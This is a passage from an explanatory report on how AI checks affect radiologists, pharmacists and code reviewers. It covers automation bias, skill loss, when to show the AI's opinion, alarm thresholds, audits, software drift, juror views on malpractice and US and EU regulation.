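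Radiologists found 20 cancers among the AI group's tagged examinations, but would have found about 36 at the control group's rate. We would expect a shortfall like this if the tags had made radiologists overlook cancers, although it is just small enough for chance alone to explain.

The recall rates don't fit that explanation so well. Radiologists in the AI group recalled a slightly larger share of the women with tagged examinations than radiologists in the control group did. If they had only been less attentive, they should have recalled a smaller share. The figures also don't support the idea that the tags prevent needless recalls.

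Neither comparison can show what the tags caused. If radiologists switched software after noticing something odd in a tagged examination, they could have moved cancers into the control group here too. Seven such switches among the 45 women with cancer would explain the whole difference in detection. The statistical correction that Eisemann and colleagues used for their main result doesn't apply to these raw counts.

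The comparison has other problems. Some readers in the control group may have seen the tags too. In most of the AI group's examinations, the other radiologist worked without Vara MG and could catch a cancer that the first missed by reading too quickly. The table also leaves out any cancers that both readers missed.

A fairer test would hide the tag on a random half of the examinations that the software considers normal. Cancers are so rare among these examinations that researchers would need about 260,000 examinations in each group to reliably detect a difference as big as the one in the table.

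Even if the software's tags caused radiologists to miss 16 cancers, its alerts led to as many as 204 cancer diagnoses.

### Why reading quickly can be reasonable

Radiologists in the AI group found about one cancer for every 7,700 tagged examinations. The mean reading time was 39 seconds, so a single radiologist would spend about 84 hours reading them for each cancer found. Spending some of that time on more suspicious images could well save more lives.

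*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models how people choose between accepting an AI's answer and working out their own, which takes effort. In the model, they accept the AI's answer unless their own would be enough of an improvement to justify the effort. For example, a radiologist might be right 95% of the time after a careful reading, while the AI is right 93% of the time. If the radiologist doesn't think a gain of two percentage points in accuracy is worth the effort, they will accept the AI's answer.

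Reading scans carefully takes effort from the radiologist, but a missed cancer mostly harms the patient. A hospital may therefore want its radiologists to read more carefully than they would choose to, particularly if it pays them by the number of scans they read.

### When the AI's opinion is wrong

Experiments with deliberate mistakes show how strongly an AI's opinion can influence people who see it before they decide. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion and gave them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

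A later study found that AI helped inexperienced readers most but may also have led them to raise more false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, radiologists looked for aneurysms in brain scans. With AI, the inexperienced readers' sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, and their average reading time fell from 228 to 164 seconds. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, though this drop could be due to chance. Across all readers, specificity was 79% with or without AI.

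People don't always trust an AI more than a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists review mammograms of 220 women after a first reader had marked anything suspicious. The first reader was either an AI or one of five other radiologists, chosen at random for each case. In half of the cases, the second readers knew whether it was an AI or a radiologist.

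When the first opinion was wrong, the odds that the second reader corrected it were about twice as high if it came from the AI rather than a radiologist. Most of these corrections removed false marks. The final decision was still right less often when the AI read first (80.8% of breasts) than when a radiologist did (85.0%). The AI had a specificity of 71.5%, compared with 84.5% for the radiologists who read first, so second readers had many more mistakes to correct when the AI read first.

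Sossavi and colleagues interpret the higher correction rate as a sign that radiologists examine an AI's opinion more critically. Another explanation is that the AI's mistakes were easier to recognise. Second readers removed 63% of its marks on large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of its marks on benign masses. However, second readers also corrected the first reader more often when they knew who it was (19% of examinations compared with 14%), so their beliefs about the source probably mattered too.

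Scepticism led the second readers to miss cancers, because they dismissed 13 correct marks from the AI. Final sensitivity after an AI reading was 85.2%, and it would have been about 92% without those dismissals. After a radiologist's reading it was 90.7%, even though the AI and the radiologists had found similar shares of the cancers in their first readings. Telling people to be more suspicious of AI could therefore prevent harmful reversals but still cause them to miss more cancers.

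In this study, 85 of the 220 women had cancer, a higher share than is typical in screening, and the decisions affected no patients. The AI also read the mammograms first, so the study tested how people check an AI's work rather than how they behave when an AI checks theirs.

### Where programmers look

An AI's comments can affect which parts of a program a reviewer examines. In a controlled experiment reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked 29 experienced programmers to review small programs in which the researchers had planted problems. The programmers wrote 24 reviews from scratch, 24 starting from a review by OpenAI's GPT-4, and 24 starting from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers prepared the starting reviews for the last 24 themselves but told the programmers that software had generated them.

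Programmers who started from GPT-4's review kept 89% of the issues in it. They reported more minor issues than those who worked from scratch, but no more of the planted problems, which outside developers rated as the most serious. In both groups, the median review included half of the planted problems. GPT-4's reviews already included 42% of them on average, so the programmers added very few.

If the programmers had searched as thoroughly as they did without AI, and had missed different problems from GPT-4, the programmers and GPT-4 would together have found about 70% of the problems. Some of the shortfall could be because GPT-4 mostly found problems that people notice anyway. But the AI's review also seems to have narrowed the programmers' search. Comments in reviews written from scratch covered 484 different lines of code in total, while comments in reviews that started from GPT-4's covered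 371, mostly near the places it had flagged.

The AI's review saved no time either. Reviews took an average of 42 minutes from scratch and 56 minutes with GPT-4's comments, though the difference could be due to chance. Even with the complete list of planted problems, reviews took 57 minutes, because the programmers had to read each comment and check it against the code. The programmers were about equally confident in all three kinds of review.

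Tests by Yang and colleagues show that AI reviewers have improved a great deal since GPT-4. A better AI would miss fewer problems, but a human reviewer who checks only what it flags would still miss every problem it missed.

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review only after the programmer has finished reviewing, which would make the AI the second reviewer. The programmer would then search the whole program before seeing the AI's comments. The experiment didn't test this order, and programmers who knew the AI's review was coming might still search less thoroughly.

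### Do people lose their skills?

The main evidence that people do worse without AI after getting used to it comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible growths on the screen. A 2025 study led by Budzyń looked at four Polish centres that had introduced this software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of skill loss among doctors.

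Budzyń and colleagues measured how often 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in colonoscopies done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these colonoscopies (226 of 795) in the three months before the AI software arrived, and in 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the association remained after adjustment for other differences.

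*Augmentation or erosion?* treats the result as an early warning, because the study had no comparison group and the patients, the season or other trends could have caused the drop. A commentary, *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, also advises caution. Once the software was available, doctors may have used it for the patients most likely to have adenomas, which would lower the detection rate in the remaining colonoscopies even if every doctor was as skilled as before.

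The drop also appeared quickly for doctors with years of experience. They may have kept their skills but paid less attention without the software, just as someone used to a spelling checker may proofread badly without one. A hospital could deal with lapses of attention by reminding doctors that the AI is off, but lost skill would take practice to rebuild.

Trainees may even benefit from AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI later scored better on quality measures than those who trained without it. The study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could easily explain the result. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a Norwegian trial designed to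 detect both gains and losses in skill, describes the evidence on the question as scarce.

Colonoscopy software gives advice while the doctor is still searching, whereas in a second review people make the whole decision before the AI responds. They therefore keep practising the skill, and a correct alarm can show them what they missed. But one correction may not teach much. When baseball's automated system ruled that an umpire's strike zone had been too small, the umpire called a larger one for the rest of the game, but Lee and colleagues could no longer detect the change at the start of the umpire's next game.

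## How should an AI check be arranged, and who answers for it?

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people do better when they see an AI's opinion before or after they decide. Hiding the opinion until afterwards keeps the person's judgement independent, but the check then only helps if somebody reconsiders the decision. How people handle disagreements with the AI therefore matters at least as much as when they see its opinion.

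### Before or after the decision

In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, Yin and colleagues asked physicians to think aloud while they diagnosed cases. Some received the AI's advice along with the patient's details, some received it after giving a first diagnosis, and some received none. Those without advice were the least accurate, and those who received it after a first diagnosis were the most accurate. This last group also studied the patient's details more thoroughly, engaged more with the AI's reasoning, and were better at telling right advice from wrong.

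The results were less encouraging in *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), a study in which 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 kinds of abnormality in X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results with the images. The other eight recorded their own findings first and could revise them after seeing the AI's results. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 findings, and about 5% of those on which the AI disagreed with them.

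Kim and colleagues say the radiologists performed better when they had the advice from the start, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Their accuracy was 91%, compared with 90% for those who decided first. Accuracy is also a poor measure here, because 93% of the possible findings were absent, so a radiologist who reported nothing would have scored 93%.

Several differences between the studies might explain why the physicians benefited from later advice and the radiologists mostly ignored it. The physicians could examine the AI's reasons, while the radiologists saw only a confidence score and a red triangle beside each suspected finding. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people dislike reopening a task they have just finished, and their radiologists had 33 findings per image to reconsider. The researchers also picked images that experts disagreed about, so a radiologist could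 reasonably treat a conflicting AI result as one more opinion.

A trial with 70 American physicians gives some support to the idea that reasons matter. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) built a GPT-4 system that compared its own diagnosis with the physician's and criticised both. Physicians who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after consulting the system. Those who consulted it from the start scored 85%, but the three-point difference could be due to chance. Unlike the veterinary radiologists, the physicians who answered first often revised their answers, and their score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. On that part of the test, however, physicians who had the AI from the start scored about nine percentage points higher.

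The AI's answers in the trial were also not always independent of the physicians' answers. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case before considering those answers, but it often repeated them. In a sample of 29 such cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in matching cases where the AI went first. A hospital can avoid this by giving the AI the case first and adding the person's decision only after the AI has recorded its own.

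Hiding the AI's result from the person also takes planning, because the AI can finish long before the person does. In the London trial run by Kelly and colleagues, the AI typically finished about 18 minutes after the mammogram, while the first human reader took about two days. The software therefore has to withhold the result until the reader has decided.

### Choosing when to raise an alarm

The best alarm threshold depends on how bad a missed error is compared with a false alarm. In the invented pharmacy example, the AI raises 278 alarms per 10,000 prescriptions at its strict threshold and 684 at a looser one. Suppose that checking an alarm counts as a loss of one unit, a needless refill as five, and a wrong drug that reaches a patient as either 100 or 30.

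| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drugs that still get through | 28 | 19 |
| Needless refills | 10 | 30 |
| Alarms to check | 278 | 684 |
| Total cost if a wrong drug costs 100 | 3,128 | 2,734 |
| Total cost if a wrong drug costs 30 | 1,168 | 1,404 |

The looser threshold is better if preventing one wrong drug is worth checking more than about 56 alarms. Only 10 of the 406 extra alarms (2.5%) are correct, compared with 29% of the alarms at the strict threshold. A pharmacy that looked only at the overall share of correct alarms would miss how low the share is among the extra ones. If the extra alarms also led pharmacists to act on 75% of correct alarms instead of 90%, about 32 wrong drugs would get through, and the looser threshold would be worse no matter how harmful a wrong drug was.

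The threshold also influences people directly. In the veterinary experiment, a red triangle appeared when the AI's confidence reached 60%. Radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start reported 48% of findings just above that level and 20% of those just below it, a gap of 28 percentage points. Among radiologists who decided before seeing them and rarely revised, the gap was 15 points, which probably came mostly from differences in the findings themselves. The triangle seems to explain much of the other 13 points, even though the radiologists could also see the exact score.

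A hospital can set different thresholds for different errors, or check only for severe ones. The radiology company vRad limits its check to five conditions, including brain bleeds, blood clots in the lungs and tears in the aorta, according to Carey in *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* The company chose them partly from its malpractice records, so the list reflects the cost of lawsuits as well as the danger to patients. After a radiologist signs a report, software compares it with the AI's reading of the scan.

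Raising alarms only when the AI is very confident also limits the number of alarms, as in the German programme. But the AI may be least confident about the same faint cancers that people miss, so this approach can remove the alarms people most need.

### Who settles a disagreement

Letting the first person decide requires the least effort, but it works badly if that person rarely reconsiders. If the pharmacists in the example acted on only 5% of correct alarms, as the veterinary radiologists did, they would correct four errors instead of 72.

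People can't be relied on to ask for help either. The veterinary radiologists said they would consult a colleague only 1% to 2% of the time when the AI flagged something they hadn't reported. Fogliato and colleagues suggest requiring a written reason, or a second radiologist's opinion, when someone rejects a confident AI finding that could be critical. They compare this to a child-welfare hotline where staff need a supervisor's approval to screen out a high-risk call.

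Sending disagreements to a third person adds a fresh judgement but takes staff time. In a simulation by Kelly and colleagues, replacing the second reader with AI raised the number of arbitrations by 60%. The third person may also dismiss correct alarms, as the London arbiters did. vRad combines the two rules. A second radiologist examines the disagreement and returns the case to the first, who decides whether to change the report.

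Acting on every alarm would prevent people from dismissing correct ones. This makes sense if the action takes little effort and is reversible, such as running another test on a piece of code. It makes less sense in breast screening. In the London study, recalling every woman whom either reader flagged would have more than tripled the number of healthy women recalled. Even in a pharmacy, refilling a prescription after every alarm could fail, because an AI that wrongly flagged the right pills would probably flag the refill too.

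If a third person decides between the first person's answer and the AI's, they should judge the case before seeing either, using the same earlier images or patient records that the first person had. They can then see the AI's marks, confidence and reasons. Reasons are often missing. The NHS screening software requires one for every recall, but Google's AI didn't supply any. It would also help to show how often similar alarms have been right, since the Stockholm radiologists gave the AI's alarms less weight than their accuracy justified.

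Drawing boxes around suspicious areas may help radiologists even on images the AI leaves unmarked. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, analysed how five radiologists read 90 chest X-rays with fake AI results. When the AI wrongly called a cancer normal, the radiologists missed 33.0% of the cancers if the system never drew boxes and 20.7% if it drew them on the images it called abnormal. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort, leaving more attention for the other images. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice could also explain the improvement.

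### Measuring errors that nobody noticed

To calculate a catch rate, a hospital needs to know how many errors the AI flagged and how many it missed. In screening, some missed cancers appear over the next few years, but by then the hospital may have replaced the software. Pharmacies can't rely on delayed outcomes, because many patients who receive the wrong drug never find out.

Sampled audits give an earlier answer. An expert who can't see the AI's results rechecks a random sample of the decisions that raised no alarm, as well as the alarms that people dismissed. In the pharmacy example, the AI flags 80 errors and misses 20 among the 9,722 prescriptions it doesn't flag. An audit of 1,000 of these would find about two errors, which scales up to about 19 missed errors and a catch rate of 80%, the true rate. But the audit could easily find none or four by chance, which would make the estimate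 100% or 67%. Sampling more heavily where errors are likely, such as among look-alike pills, gives a better estimate for the same work, provided the calculation corrects for the uneven sampling.

Planted test cases avoid the wait because the hospital already knows the answers. Suppose its pharmacy adds 200 wrong fills to the day's work. The AI would flag 180 of them, a sensitivity of 90%. The pharmacists approve 20 of the 200, and the AI flags 12 of those 20, a catch rate of 60%. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, and frequent tests may keep people unusually alert. The pharmacy also has to remove every planted fill before it reaches a patient.

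Hiding the AI's output shows how people perform without it. Before launch, a hospital can run new software without showing staff the results, as Kelly and colleagues did. After launch, the hospital could test for complacency by choosing shifts at random, telling staff that those shifts will have no AI check, and comparing their first decisions with those made on other shifts. To protect patients, the software could still send serious alarms to a supervisor during the shifts without a check.

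### Drift and software updates

An AI's catch rate can change even if nobody changes the software. In the older NHS mammograms, the AI flagged 10.9% of women scanned on a newer model of Hologic X-ray machine and 6.3% of those scanned on an older one. Newer machines may also be why Kelly and colleagues had to reset the threshold in London.

A manager who tracks the share of cases flagged will notice some changes quickly but learn little about missed cancers. During the last four weeks of the London trial, the software read about 1,400 mammograms a week, of which about 11 showed cancer. If the flagged share rose from 6% to 12%, there would be about 84 extra alarms a week, and the manager would notice at once. But a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% would add only about one missed cancer a week, which could be hard to distinguish from chance variation for weeks.

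Before installing an AI update, a hospital can run the old and new versions on the same stored cases and examine every case where their results differ. The stored cases should include errors that people missed, because an update may only get better at catching errors that people already catch. They should also include recent images, or the test won't reveal a problem with new imaging machines.

### How jurors judge a missed warning

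A dismissed AI alarm can become evidence in court. Researchers at Brown University asked mock jurors to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided against the radiologist.

| What jurors learned | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
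| AI missed it too, and 1% of its normal results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Jurors judged the radiologist more harshly if the AI had found the problem. Telling them that half of the AI's alarms were false removed this effect for the brain bleed but made much less difference for the cancer. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), lead author Michael Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI gets everything right. In a second review, far more than half of the alarms may be false. In Scotland about 99% were, and nobody has tested how jurors would respond to a rate that high.

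Deciding before seeing the AI's result seems to protect radiologists from liability. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a later experiment with the same brain bleed, in which 106 of 142 jurors (75%) sided against a radiologist who had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's alarm. When the radiologist had read it both before and after the alarm, 74 of 140 (53%) did, close to the 56% for a radiologist without AI. But the radiologist who read the scan before the alarm had also read it twice, so jurors may have been rewarding the extra effort instead of the independent first decision.

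Real cases differ from these experiments because jurors hear from experts and discuss the case with each other. Most malpractice cases settle before reaching a jury, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

Doctors may judge each other in a similar way, which matters in Germany because courts there rely heavily on medical experts they appoint themselves. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked Americans and Germans about a doctor whose choice of chemotherapy dose had harmed a patient. On a seven-point scale, Americans rated a non-standard dose 5.16 for reasonableness if the AI had recommended it, but 4.74 if the AI had recommended the standard dose and the doctor had overruled it. German doctors made a similar distinction,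 but other Germans didn't.

### Accepting alarms for self-protection

If dismissing a correct alarm is legally risky, radiologists may accept alarms they believe are false. Grayson Baird, one of the Brown researchers, warns that patients then face anxiety and unnecessary tests. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some hospitals permanently store AI findings on the images, and cites a survey in which over half of breast radiologists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

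In a chest X-ray experiment, Bernstein and colleagues tested whether storing the AI's result affects radiologists' decisions. Radiologists recommended an unnecessary follow-up scan for 86.0% of the AI's false alarms when they believed the hospital would keep the result, and for 80.5% when they believed it would delete it. With eight false alarms and five radiologists, the difference is about two decisions. Without AI, they recommended follow-up for 51.4% of the same patients, so the false alarms had a much larger effect than the record.

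Defensive acceptance could still do a lot of harm in a real programme. If the Scottish arbiters had recalled every woman the AI flagged, recalls from the check would have risen from 55 to 1,345, or about one in eight women screened.

A hospital should store its alarms with the reason for each dismissal rather than delete them. Deleting them would remove some of the pressure, but it would also destroy the data the hospital needs to find out which dismissals were wrong. Kusterbeck reports a similar argument about computer findings in emergency departments, that a note shows the doctor considered the problem even if the doctor turns out to be wrong. A short list of standard reasons, such as "unchanged since the last scan", would keep the extra work small. The hospital should also keep figures on how many alarms are false, since jurors were more lenient when they knew these figures.

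### What the law requires

Malpractice law mainly concerns the clinician. In the United States and Germany, a patient has to show that the doctor owed a duty of care, failed to meet it and caused the injury. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* describes how AI complicates this, because a developer or hospital may share the blame. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of radiologists expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

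In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration regulates medical image analysis software as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises doctors and pharmacists, provided they can examine the basis for its advice themselves, but the exemption doesn't cover image analysis. A mammogram checker therefore counts as a device, while a program that compares prescriptions with drug leaflets may not. Since 2022, US law has also let developers get planned changes to a device authorised in advance, so they don't have to apply again for each one.

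The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires hospitals using medical AI that it classes as high-risk to monitor how the system works, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and assign trained people to oversee it. The system's design must let those people override it and help them stay aware of automation bias. Under the Act's original timetable, these duties apply to medical devices from August 2027. Neither the American nor the European rules set similar requirements for AI that reviews ordinary program code.

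European patients may also have a claim against the manufacturer. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* explains that a radiologist is normally liable only if at fault, whereas defective equipment can create liability without fault. A revised EU directive explicitly extends this product liability to software, and member states must write it into national law by December 9, 2026. A missed cancer would not by itself prove that the software was defective, because even a good checker misses some.
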